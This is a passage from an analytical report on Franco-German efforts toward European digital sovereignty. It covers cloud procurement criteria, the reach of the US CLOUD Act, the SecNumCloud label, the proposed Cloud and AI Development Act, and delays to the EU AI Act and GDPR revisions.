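| Implementation and enforcement | Whether Europeans can enforce their conditions on a supplier: its headquarters, ownership and compliance with EU law |
| Design, deployment and use | Research, skills and the ability to build and master the technology |
| Economic value | How much of the value, research and skilled work stays in Europe |
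| Data protection | Safeguards for the most sensitive data, including against foreign extraterritorial laws |
| Substitutability | Whether a customer can change supplier within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost |
| Infrastructure resilience | Secure computing capacity, energy, networks and supply chains, under domestic control |

The enforcement dimension comes closest to a nationality test. One of its measures is to use products from a provider whose "top-holding company" has its headquarters in an EU country. Amazon's Luxembourg company would fail because its ultimate parent is American. The governments allow an exception, "under certain risk-based conditions", for providers from a "trusted international partner state", meaning one that respects human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law, and meets basic data protection standards.

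The governments name no trusted partners. Japan and Canada would presumably qualify. The United States matters most commercially, but it was an awkward case on 17 June because Washington had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's newest models for foreigners five days earlier. Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) called the suspension a reminder that rules can change overnight. Governments could still argue that the United States meets every condition if they wanted to keep buying from Microsoft, or cite the suspension if they wanted to stop.

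Headquarters do not decide the matter alone, because strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, "depending on the context". The simplest way to do this is a weighted average. A buyer scores a product on each dimension, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects its importance for the job, and adds up the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆, where the six weights add up to 1.

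The Joint Paper contains no weights, scale or pass mark, but it does include the principle that sovereignty should count for more as the risk rises. Under that principle, sovereignty should count for more for a hospital's patient records than for a town's swimming-pool timetable.

The two governments call the definition "legally non-binding" and address it mainly to the Commission and the other member states. It does not cover defence or national security. It creates no duty to invest and imposes no conditions on what private companies buy, though companies may use the criteria to examine their own dependencies. The enforcement measures also have to respect the EU's trade commitments. Wildberger said he wanted to win support for the definition from as many member states as possible and write it into coming legislation, which is the only way it could gain legal force.

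A revived Franco-German Forum for the Future, which the two digital ministries coordinate, is to produce the planned catalogue of sovereign products. It will also work on a method for measuring what digital dependencies cost businesses, according to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026).

### A ministry chooses a cloud

The bidders, scores and weights in this example are invented. A ministry needs cloud services and has three offers. The first is from a French-owned cloud company that uses mostly open-source software but has only two data centres. The second is from an American provider that would store the data in Frankfurt. The third is from a European company that runs American software under licence in its own buildings, much as Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, does with Microsoft's.

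The ministry has two jobs to place, a public website with storm maps and the country's tax records, and it scores each offer from 0 to 5. Anyone may read the storm maps, but the site has to withstand millions of visitors during a storm, so the ministry gives most of the weight to resilience and good tools. For the tax records, it cares most about data protection and enforcement.

| Dimension | French cloud | American provider | European firm, American software | Weight for storm maps | Weight for tax records |
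|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 30% |
| Design and use | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 5% |
| Economic value | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| Data protection | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 35% |
| Substitutability | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 15% |
| Resilience | 2 | 4 | 3 | 40% | 10% |
| **Total, storm maps** | 3.00 | 3.25 | 2.95 | | |
| **Total, tax records** | 4.05 | 1.95 | 3.35 | | |

The American provider wins for the storm maps and comes last by a wide margin for the tax records. This seems sensible, and a flat rule to buy European could not produce it. But the result is sensitive to the weights. If the ministry moved ten points of weight on the storm maps from resilience to enforcement, the French cloud would win by 3.30 to 2.95. An official who knew which bidder the minister preferred could find weights that made that bidder win.

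The tax records example also shows the trouble with letting high scores offset low ones. The European company with American software scores 3.35 overall and would win if the French cloud did not bid. Yet it scores 1 for substitutability, because the ministry would build its systems around software that only one American company can supply and update. If the US government ordered that company to stop, the installed copy would probably keep running for a while, but without security fixes, and a high score for data protection would not change that.

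The ministry could deal with this by setting a minimum score. If it required at least 2 in every dimension for critical systems, both offers that depend on American companies would drop out. The one remaining bidder would have little reason to keep its price down. Price is not among the six dimensions, although the governments say that cost efficiency applies when states spend public money.

Trade law could also undermine the scores. The American provider gets 1 for enforcement largely because of its parent company's location. If the GPA covers the contract, a buyer may not treat a locally established company less favourably because it is foreign-owned. The ministry would need a reason that concerns the service itself, such as a foreign government's ability to read the data or switch the service off.

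### What Macron asked for, and asked for again

Macron wanted European preference to be a guiding principle, starting with public procurement. The Joint Paper does not use the term, and its nearest equivalents go no further than procurement. They are the headquarters criterion, which a supplier's other strengths can outweigh, and a "toolbox for strategic public procurement" that the paper does not describe further. German reluctance is probably part of the explanation. France called for a "Buy European" procurement policy at the summit, and Wildberger reportedly declined to support it (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025).

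Still, the French side got a criterion that bases a company's nationality on its ultimate parent rather than its local subsidiary, in a document that the German government also endorsed politically. That document is a more useful starting point for a future EU law than a speech.

Macron continued to ask for more than the Joint Paper, which would not reserve a market for anyone. On 18 June, the day after it came out, he toured VivaTech and met French technology companies and startups, according to Élysée's *Déplacement au salon VivaTechnology* (2026). At the Élysée reception the next day, he made his appeal to prefer European technology. Lellouche noted that Macron was defending his technology record a few months before the end of his term, and said the appeal raised the question of whether to reserve "our markets" for Mistral AI and other alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers.

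Macron's appeal for open-source software fits the paper better, since the governments also want such software to play an important part in making suppliers replaceable. But it is slightly at odds with a European preference, because open-source software reduces the danger of a cut-off even when it isn't European. Anyone can inspect, copy and run it, so a French ministry can use a Californian program without needing permission from anyone in California. It is also unclear whose headquarters would count under the headquarters criterion.

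By October 2026 Macron was making the same demand for cars. Euronews' *Paris motor show* (2026) reported that he called at the show for a European preference against China. EU trade law leaves much more freedom to apply such a preference against China than against the United States.

### Costs, retaliation and loopholes

The obvious objection is that a preference makes public services more expensive. Ma (2026), in *Brussels procurement overhaul seen as targeting China*, relayed warnings from Chinese analysts that excluding cheap suppliers would raise costs for European public bodies and give domestic companies only temporary relief. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and China gives its own products a 20% price advantage in public procurement, but the argument is standard economics. EU auditors have already complained that too few companies compete for public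 contracts and that buyers increasingly rely on single bids. A rule that removes bidders would make this worse.

Supporters can reply that a bonus, unlike a reserved contract, limits the extra cost in advance, and that a customer who can't leave a dominant supplier will pay later anyway. Many of them want a preference that encourages buying European without requiring it. In France Digitale's *From Ambition to Action* (2025), a statement from the day before the summit, technology associations asked for "an incentive – not an obligation", covering everything from hardware to applications. The German Startup Association and the German AI Association signed it, so the demand was not only French.

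Large business customers supported a European preference more strongly for the state than for themselves. The *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty* by Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and Voice supports a "clear and assertive" preference in public procurement and denies that this is protectionism. For private companies, the four associations ask for incentives, including tax measures. This suggests that the organisations they represent, which buy a great deal of software, expect European products to be worse or more expensive.

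China has already retaliated once. In June 2025 the Commission barred Chinese companies from most large public contracts for medical devices in the EU, because China had been shutting out European ones. Within weeks, China barred European companies from its own large contracts, except those that manufacture in China. Macron's answer, that the Chinese exclude Europeans anyway, is fairly convincing in this case, because European exporters had little access to lose.

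It works less well for the United States, where European companies have and use treaty rights. If the EU broke the GPA, Washington could seek permission to withdraw some of those rights, apart from the tariffs and chip restrictions that Trump threatened in 2025. There is already a similar dispute over defence money. In September 2026 twelve governments, including Germany's, opposed the strict European preference that France wanted for defence projects in the EU's next budget, Euractiv reported, and an American paper urged EU lawmakers to accept "made in NATO" products as well. One diplomat told Euractiv that "Paris is isolated", although another defended the French position, saying that this was EU money. Defence has its own alliances and rules, so governments may not take the same positions on cloud services, but France will meet many of the same opponents.

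A protected supplier may also stay weak. In 2012 the French state invested in two rival domestic cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, but neither won enough customers. The telecoms company SFR absorbed Numergy, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020. In many categories there may also be no good European bidder to prefer, because the EU relies on non-EU providers for over 80% of its digital products and services, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026).

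Sceptics will cite that story as evidence that governments are bad at picking technology companies. Macron's supporters can answer that the state gave the two companies capital when they lacked orders, which Merz's "anchor customer" would have supplied. The second argument has some merit, since a company learns more from a demanding customer than from a shareholder. But the customer has to be free to leave if the product stays bad, which is a reason to prefer a bonus that shrinks over time to reserved contracts.

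Finally, foreign companies can try to become European on paper. An American provider can set up a company in Dublin or license its software to a French partner. The headquarters criterion would exclude the Dublin company, and the ownership transparency that the governments demand, which extends to subcontractors, would help expose more elaborate arrangements. Neither measure would identify the licensed software, so a buyer would need the substitutability score for that.

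A supplier that passes a headquarters test when it wins a contract can also fail it later, if a non-European company buys it. In November 2025, the American company Kyndryl announced that it planned to buy Solvinity, a Dutch company that hosts part of the system Dutch citizens use to log in to government websites. The Commission's procurement proposal includes rules for ending existing contracts on security grounds. A ministry that used them would still have to move its data, so it would need an exit plan and a second supplier ready before the takeover.

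## How did France want sensitive data protected?

Macron wanted Europeans to keep their most sensitive data away from companies that foreign governments can give orders to. In Berlin he backed stronger safeguards and warned of the "extraterritorial enforcement of foreign laws" if Europe kept storing sensitive information on non-European platforms, TRT World reported. France already had such a rule, based on a security label that foreign-controlled cloud companies cannot get, and had spent years trying to persuade the rest of the EU to adopt a similar one.

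### How an American warrant reaches a server near Paris

Europeans in this debate mention the American CLOUD Act of 2018 (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) more often than any other law. It came out of a dispute that began in 2013, when American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account in a drugs case. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails because it stored them in Dublin, Ireland, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

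Under the CLOUD Act, a cloud or communications company subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Moving the server to Europe therefore does not by itself exempt the data.

Suppose a French hospital rents storage from Microsoft in a data centre near Paris, and American prosecutors are investigating an insurance fraud. To get a warrant, the prosecutors must convince an American judge that a particular account probably contains evidence of the crime. They then serve the warrant on Microsoft in the United States, without going through the hospital or a French court. If Microsoft's American staff can retrieve the files, or tell the French subsidiary to do so, Microsoft controls them and must hand them over. A court can also forbid Microsoft from telling the hospital about the warrant.

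Microsoft could object that this would break European law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad, and the usual route is a treaty that lets one country's authorities ask the other's for help. But the CLOUD Act gives companies a specific right to object only if the foreign country has signed an agreement with Washington. By the Berlin summit, Britain and Australia had signed one, but the EU had not. Without an agreement, a judge weighs the two countries' interests and can still order Microsoft to comply, and the company would then have to break either American or European law.

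The CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it concerns criminal investigations and particular accounts. Fears about mass surveillance have more to do with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American intelligence agencies have made providers help them collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The EU claims a power similar to the CLOUD Act's. Since August 2026, under its e-Evidence Regulation, a prosecutor in one member state can order a company offering services in the EU to produce data, wherever the company stores it.

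In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. The legal risk is real, but there is little public evidence that American prosecutors have used their powers to obtain data from European governments.

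A foreign government can also order a company to stop serving someone. After Trump imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email account, the Associated Press reported. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026), an article for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, argues that an American president could in theory "shut down our economies with the stroke of a pen". That seems exaggerated, because much European software runs on the customer's own machines and a general shutdown would ruin the American companies' foreign business. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a milder and more plausible example of a cutoff.

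### What encryption and European ownership change

Encryption helps if the customer alone holds the key. Microsoft could then give the prosecutors only encrypted files, along with records of who used the account and when. This works well for backups and archives but badly for a patient-record system, a search function or a chatbot, because a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it. Some newer processors keep data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, but then the hospital has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American. Encryption also doesn't stop a supplier from switching the service off.

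A European-owned cloud company has no American parent company that a court could order to act. If a French cloud company also has no business in the United States, American prosecutors will in practice have to ask the French authorities for help.

European ownership protects data less well when the company operates abroad. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to hand over data about accounts on servers in France, Britain and Australia. An Ontario judge upheld the order in September 2025, reasoning that the company did business in Canada, although French law forbids OVHcloud to hand over such data outside official channels. So European ownership reduces the number of governments that can reach the data, perhaps to one or two, but the number also depends on where else the company has offices. Neither ownership nor server location will stop a foreign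 intelligence agency from breaking into the servers.

### The French label

France's answer is SecNumCloud, a qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has awarded to cloud services since 2016. Most of its requirements are strict but ordinary security measures. Providers have to control who enters the data centre, separate customers from one another, encrypt data, log what administrators do and detect attacks. Independent auditors check compliance before ANSSI decides whether to award the qualification, which lasts up to three years.

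In March 2022 ANSSI added protection against non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and must store and process customers' data there. No single shareholder from outside the EU may own more than 24% of the capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may own no more than 39%. Any non-European supplier the provider relies on must have no technical means of accessing the data. The provider must also be able to keep the service running on its own.

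Since 2021, French government policy has required ministries to choose a SecNumCloud service, or an equivalent one, when they put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud. A law of May 2024 extended the principle to many state agencies. It covers data that is secret by law or that the state needs for its essential tasks, if a leak could endanger public order, security, health or intellectual property. Private companies do not have to use SecNumCloud unless a customer asks for it.

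The French state has been slow to follow this policy. Its Health Data Hub, which gathers medical data for research, started on Microsoft's cloud in 2019. The health minister promised in 2020 to move it within two years, but it was still there in 2025.

SecNumCloud allows American software. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in French data centres with its own staff and inspects Google's updates before installing them. ANSSI qualified the S3NS service in December 2025, a month after the Berlin summit. Bleu, the Orange and Capgemini venture, follows the same model with Microsoft's software. An American prosecutor could serve a warrant on Google, but Google would have no access to the data. A ban on software exports would still cut S3NS off from Google's updates.

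### The dispute over a European certificate

France tried to write the same protection into EU rules through the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services, or EUCS. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has worked on it since the Commission requested a scheme in 2019. The scheme was meant to replace national labels with a single certificate at several security levels. France wanted the top level to require European control, as SecNumCloud does.

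The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Ireland were among the countries that worked to weaken this ownership requirement, according to Chimits and colleagues. The disagreement was partly about open markets and partly about security. American companies sell some of the best cyber defences, and the countries most exposed to Russian and Chinese attacks consider them essential. A draft in March 2024 dropped the requirement. Orange, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom were among the companies that protested, and the scheme stalled.

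Chimits and colleagues do not put Germany in either camp, though they describe the Germans as long reluctant to embrace digital sovereignty. German practice differed from French practice. The federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has its own catalogue of cloud security criteria, called C5, which requires providers to disclose which countries' laws apply to them. C5 sets no limit on foreign shareholders, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all hold C5 reports. German customers learn about the legal risk and decide whether to accept it, whereas the French state has already made that decision for its most sensitive data.

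### What changed in Berlin

At the summit, France and Germany jointly called for the highest standards of protection for the most sensitive data, including protection against extraterritorial laws. Chimits and colleagues consider this the first explicit political agreement between the two countries on the subject. The French and German cybersecurity agencies also agreed to work together on cloud security standards.

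The agreement between the agencies may prove the more useful of the two. ANSSI and the BSI write the criteria that auditors apply, and a common set would cover the EU's two largest economies even if the EUCS never appeared. But agreeing to cooperate on standards falls well short of agreeing on a 24% limit for foreign shareholders. *Cloud & Data Sovereignty*, the German ministry BMDS's description of the summit's cloud panel, combines safeguards against access by "non-EU jurisdictions" with "risk-based security standards", and a risk-based standard could still allow American providers. Four of the five panellists came from the European cloud companies Scaleway, Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits and OVHcloud, all of which stood to gain from stricter rules.

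In June 2026 both governments included protection against extraterritorial laws in one of the six dimensions of their Joint Paper. The Commission had already proposed a law on the subject.

### Four levels of sovereignty

That law, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), deals with the EUCS dispute by separating two questions that France had wanted to answer together. The EUCS, on which the Commission plans to resume work, would test a service's technical security, while CADA would test who controls the service. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the proposal as an attempt to scale up ideas from national schemes, notably SecNumCloud.

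CADA would create four "Union assurance levels", and a service at one level would also have to meet the requirements of the lower levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the criteria.

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Other main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, with one condition about software flaws | A company, infrastructure and customer data in the EU | The provider itself, then a national authority (small and medium-sized firms are exempt from this second check) |
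| 2 | Allowed if the provider can prevent foreign access, disruption and enforcement of foreign sanctions | Staff and technical support in the EU, audits of security-relevant foreign code, a plan for replacing foreign software | Independent auditor, then a national authority |
| 3 | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country | Staff who are EU citizens | As for level 2 |
| 4 | Forbidden | No foreign control over how the software develops, and the highest cybersecurity certificate | As for level 2 |

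The level 1 condition seems to be aimed at China. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021. American companies should have little trouble meeting level 1.

Most of the argument about American companies will probably be over level 2. Amazon, for example, opened a separate "European Sovereign Cloud" in Brandenburg in January 2026. It set up German companies to run the service but still owns all of it. To reach level 2, Amazon would have to convince an auditor that the American parent could neither read customers' data nor interrupt the service. The authority in the country where a provider has its main establishment makes the first decision on an application. For several large American companies, that country could be Ireland,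 one of those that resisted the French criteria in the EUCS. France could object, and the Commission would make the final decision.

The control test at levels 3 and 4 is broader than SecNumCloud's but less predictable. An auditor would have to trace every owner of at least 5% of the capital or votes and examine vetoes, board appointments, loans and very long supply contracts. The annexes set no fixed ceiling like the French 24%, so two auditors could disagree about the same company.

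The Commission notes in the annexes that a joint venture between a European and a foreign company can qualify, apparently at level 3. S3NS and Bleu would therefore have a good chance of reaching that level. Level 4 looks out of reach for them, because Google and Microsoft decide how the underlying software develops. It is less clear how auditors would treat open-source programs such as Kubernetes, which is hosted by an American foundation and used by much of the cloud industry. A provider could argue that nobody controls code that anyone may copy and maintain. The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

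### Whom CADA would bind

The duties would fall mainly on public buyers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would make level 1 the minimum for public bodies. Each member state would have a year from the law's entry into force to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as defence, policing, justice, health and energy, and to decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. If an activity had to change provider, the government would have up to 12 months to move it. The Commission could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level.

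The choice of "public order" probably has to do with the GPA's exception for public order. The EU could defend an ownership test more easily under that exception than as help for European industry.

A public body could buy an unrecognised service in exceptional cases, if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bidder, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The scope of the last exception would depend largely on how broadly officials interpreted "disproportionate". Private companies in critical sectors, such as banks and power companies, could at first choose whether to assess their own cloud risks, but the Commission could later make this compulsory.

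CADA also includes a modest European preference. Buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would have to give bidders some credit for contributing to European industry, but this credit must be "ancillary and not decisive".

### How close the proposal comes to the French demand

CADA would put France's ownership test into EU law, which France failed to do through the EUCS. At level 4, the test would go further than SecNumCloud by covering control of the software as well as of the company. CADA would also require every member state to examine its sensitive systems, including states that have never had a policy like France's.

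However, the test would apply to a fairly small part of the public sector. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) estimate that about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1. They conclude that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence on a few foreign providers. They also warn that it could limit how much protection public bodies can require, and recommend letting them demand higher levels for activities unrelated to public order. This matters to France because its 2024 law also protects data for its value as intellectual property. France could try to classify more activities as matters of public order, but the Commission would review its choices.

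At level 3, the Commission could also approve a foreign country that met six conditions, which would allow companies from that country to apply. The country would need adequate protection of personal data, a market open to European cloud companies and equal access to its public contracts. It could have no laws that allow improper access to non-personal data, none that force a provider to interrupt its services or enforce foreign sanctions, and none that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

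The United States would struggle to meet several of these. The suspension of Anthropic's models, nine days after the Commission published the proposal, is close to a clear case of impeding supply. But the Commission would decide, and an American government could press for approval in trade talks. Warso and Irion want a public consultation and a published assessment for each country, which would at least make a political favour easier to spot.

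In November 2026 the European Parliament began to work on changes to the law. Its members wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reported that Parliament's draft report would extend mandatory sovereignty requirements to private operators of critical services. That would go beyond what France requires at home. Parliament can still change the draft before settling its position.

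Connect Europe, the association of large European telecoms operators, welcomed the general direction of the draft but urged caution about this extension. Its members sell cloud services and would also have to follow the new rules as critical operators. Connect Europe (2026) supports common sovereignty criteria and using public demand to help European providers, as long as the requirements are "ambitious but proportionate".

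The Council had called for stronger digital sovereignty before the proposal came out, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). That is a general aim, and the member states still have to agree on the details that divided them over the EUCS. Chimits and colleagues report that after Trump's return to office, the Netherlands became open to a minimum share of European cloud services in government systems, but did not accept the strictly European model that France wanted. A system of levels suits the Dutch position, since the Netherlands could accept level 4 for defence and keep American providers for most other uses.

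### Cost, security and choice

American technology companies object to the whole approach through their trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google. Its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), calls the proposal discriminatory and warns that it would fragment the market. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, the Commission replies that American companies would find the top two levels hard to reach because of American law, not because of a European preference. This is only partly convincing. The conditions for approving a country do concern its laws, but until the Commission approves a country, level 3 excludes its companies however well they protect their customers.

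The security objection is more serious. The largest American providers see attacks all over the world and can spend far more on security than a mid-sized European company. In Ukraine, for example, parliament allowed the government to move state data abroad a few days before the Russian invasion in February 2022, and Amazon and Microsoft helped move it out of range of Russian missiles. Failing an ownership test would have been a poor reason to refuse their help. For a country that worries more about Russia than about the United States, an American provider may well be the safer choice.

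The usual reply is that the two risks need different remedies. A very secure American data centre offers no protection against a lawful American order, because the company itself carries it out. SecNumCloud and the upper levels of CADA also include demanding security requirements, so a European company cannot qualify through ownership alone. This is fair, but a certificate sets a minimum, and the best service on the market could still be much more secure than one that just passes.

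Ownership tests also cost money and leave buyers with fewer services to choose from. S3NS began with only part of Google's catalogue, and a provider has to pay for audits and separate staff however many customers it has. Chimits and colleagues accept that doing without some foreign products may at first be "more expensive, less efficient, or more complex". They compare the expense to the billions that Europeans are spending to depend less on the United States for defence. That comparison is sound for military data and police files but much weaker for a town library's catalogue, which is a good reason to have levels and to keep most public services at the lowest one.

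The Commission has already tried buying this way. In October 2025, a month before the Berlin summit, it opened a tender for sovereign cloud services for the EU's institutions, worth up to €180 million over six years. It graded bidders partly on exposure to foreign law and control of the supply chain. Presenting CADA in June 2026, Virkkunen said the tender had succeeded and had shown that reliable European providers could deliver such services (Virkkunen and Jørgensen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*). Suitable companies did bid, but it will only become clear over the life of the contracts how well they run the services. The sum is also tiny compared with what Europeans spend each year on American cloud services and software.

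## What did "innovate before regulating" mean for EU law?

"We prioritised during the past few years regulation of our domestic players," Macron said in Berlin, according to AFP. He said this had to change: "We have to innovate before regulating." He had made a similar complaint in December 2023, a few days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, when he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

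France and Germany wanted lighter rules on AI and data, so that European companies could develop products faster. Despite the slogan, they also wanted stricter competition rules for the biggest cloud companies, which are American. Each demand had its own panel in the programme of the *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*. In the morning, ministers discussed the digital omnibus as a "fast track to more competitiveness". In the afternoon, a panel on "fairer markets" discussed the DMA. Blankertz noticed that the DMA was the only regulation speakers praised.

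### Whom the EU had been regulating

Macron's account of the past is doubtful. At the time of the summit, the DMA bound seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Only Booking is based in Europe, and its parent company is American. The DSA's strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Few European platforms are that large, though the German fashion retailer Zalando is. The largest GDPR fine so far is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

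Macron's argument is stronger if he meant the burden of the rules rather than which companies they target. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to companies of almost any size. A ten-person start-up in Nantes has to understand the same data protection law as Google, with far fewer customers to spread the legal costs over. It also has to comply from its first day, whereas an American start-up can grow at home before dealing with European law.

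On this reading, the two demands are compatible because the EU would loosen the laws that apply to everyone, especially for small companies, and tighten those that apply only to companies above a certain size. Whether the EU did this depends on who benefits from the looser rules.

### The AI Act delay

Le Hénanff told the summit that France and Germany wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year, according to *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025). The rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, cover software for hiring, marking exams and assessing loan applications, among other uses. They require suppliers to manage the risks, check the quality of their data and make sure that a person can oversee the system.

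On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules by up to 16 months, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explained. It also proposed giving generative AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output as AI-generated. The separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that Mistral makes, had applied since August 2025, and the proposal did not postpone them. Heise online described a one-year postponement for large language models, and Blankertz a 12-month delay of the AI Act, but neither description matches the proposal.

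The Commission's reason was that the technical standards were late. A standard turns a general duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into tests that an engineer can run, and a company that follows it can presume it complies with the law. According to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European standards bodies expected that the full set might not be ready before December 2026. Companies would have had to comply four months earlier.

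So the Commission proposed a delay of variable length. Once it announced that the standards and guidance were ready, the rules would apply six months later to uses such as hiring and 12 months later to AI inside regulated products. If it made the announcement on 1 March 2027, for example, a maker of CV-sorting software would have to comply by September. If it made no announcement, the rules would still take effect on a final date.

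Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new law, Regulation 2026/1744, sets fixed dates, listed in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 law |
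|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The same law bans "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, so the first legislation to follow from the call to innovate before regulating also added a new ban.

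France and Germany got a longer delay to the high-risk rules than the year they had asked for, but it did little for the companies Macron most wanted to help. The rules mainly concern companies that build or use products for particular sensitive purposes, while Mistral sells models. The delay also applies to foreign companies, so an American supplier of recruitment software gets the same 16 months as a French one.

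A later deadline also doesn't make compliance cheaper. The Commission estimates the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). That would barely affect SAP but would matter to a start-up with one product and no revenue, though it is still less than an engineer's annual salary.

Some systems may be exempt for longer than 16 months. The AI Act's high-risk rules generally don't cover systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches CV-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting those rules, although systems that public authorities use must eventually comply.

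Le Hénanff defended the delay by saying that the Act came with "too many uncertainties", which slowed innovation, according to Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. This argument is convincing where standards are missing, because a company can't test its product against standards that haven't been written. Wildberger went further and argued for building products first and then taking their safety seriously. That approach suits software whose faults are easy to see and repair, but it suits hiring software less well because rejected applicants may never learn that a program turned them down.

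### Personal data

Chimits and colleagues report that France and Germany also supported revising the GDPR. The Commission put this revision in a separate proposal from the AI Act changes, and that proposal was the more controversial of the two.

The biggest dispute was about training AI on personal data. The Commission wanted to confirm that developers may do this without asking for consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Why this was a good AND bad week for digital sovereignty* (Geese, 2025) that the Commission wanted to remove people's option to object. That seems to be a mistake, since the proposal includes an unconditional right to opt out, according to MoFo. In her press release, appended to the same newsletter, Geese is more careful and questions only whether the safeguards will be effective.

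That narrower doubt is reasonable. People can't opt out unless they know who is using their data, and someone who posted on a parenting forum in 2011 has no idea which developers have copied those posts. Removing a person's data from a model after training is also difficult.

A second change concerned the definition of personal data. Suppose an advertising company buys a list showing that user 48213 has been reading about kidney disease. If the company has no reasonable way to find out who the user is, the list might no longer count as personal data for that company, and the GDPR would not apply to its use of the list. Geese objects that advertisers don't need a name to target someone. In this example, the company could still show user 48213 advertisements for a fake cure. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities jointly urged Parliament and the Council not to adopt the new definition.

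Other parts of the package were less contentious. Geese herself welcomed a plan to replace many cookie banners with a signal that people set once in their browser. The omnibus also covers incident reporting, according to a Council of the EU document. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several authorities under several laws. The Commission wanted a single place for these reports, which would save work without taking any rights away from patients.

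The data proposals moved more slowly than the AI delay, and the GDPR changes were still a proposal eight months after the Berlin summit. On 17 July 2026, France and Germany called for "more ambition" in the negotiations on the digital omnibus and set up a high-level working group to help conclude them, according to the German government's *Conclusion of the 26. Franco-German Ministerial Council* (2026).

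They are also the weakest part of Macron's case for European companies. Easier access to personal data most helps the companies that already have a lot of it. In May 2025, after a German court refused to stop it, Meta began training its AI on European adults' public posts, also on the ground of legitimate interest. The Commission's text would give Meta more legal certainty for something it already does. Mistral, which has no social network, would gain the same right but has far less data of its own.

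The EU could limit the relief to smaller companies, and the omnibus already contains some exemptions for them. But Geese opposes these too, because the harm an AI system causes doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it. A start-up's faulty credit software can reject a borrower as unfairly as a bank's. There is no obvious way to avoid favouring the largest companies, as relief for everyone does, without leaving the customers of small companies with less protection.

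### One company law for 27 countries

Macron's favourite reform was the 28th regime for innovative companies, which had nothing to do with privacy or AI. He called it "the best simplification" a week after Berlin, at an AI event in the Grand Palais in Paris, Science|Business reported. He also said Europeans needed to dismantle "the tariffs we inflicted on our own economies". At Davos in January, he again argued for simplification, alongside European preference and more investment in innovation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026).

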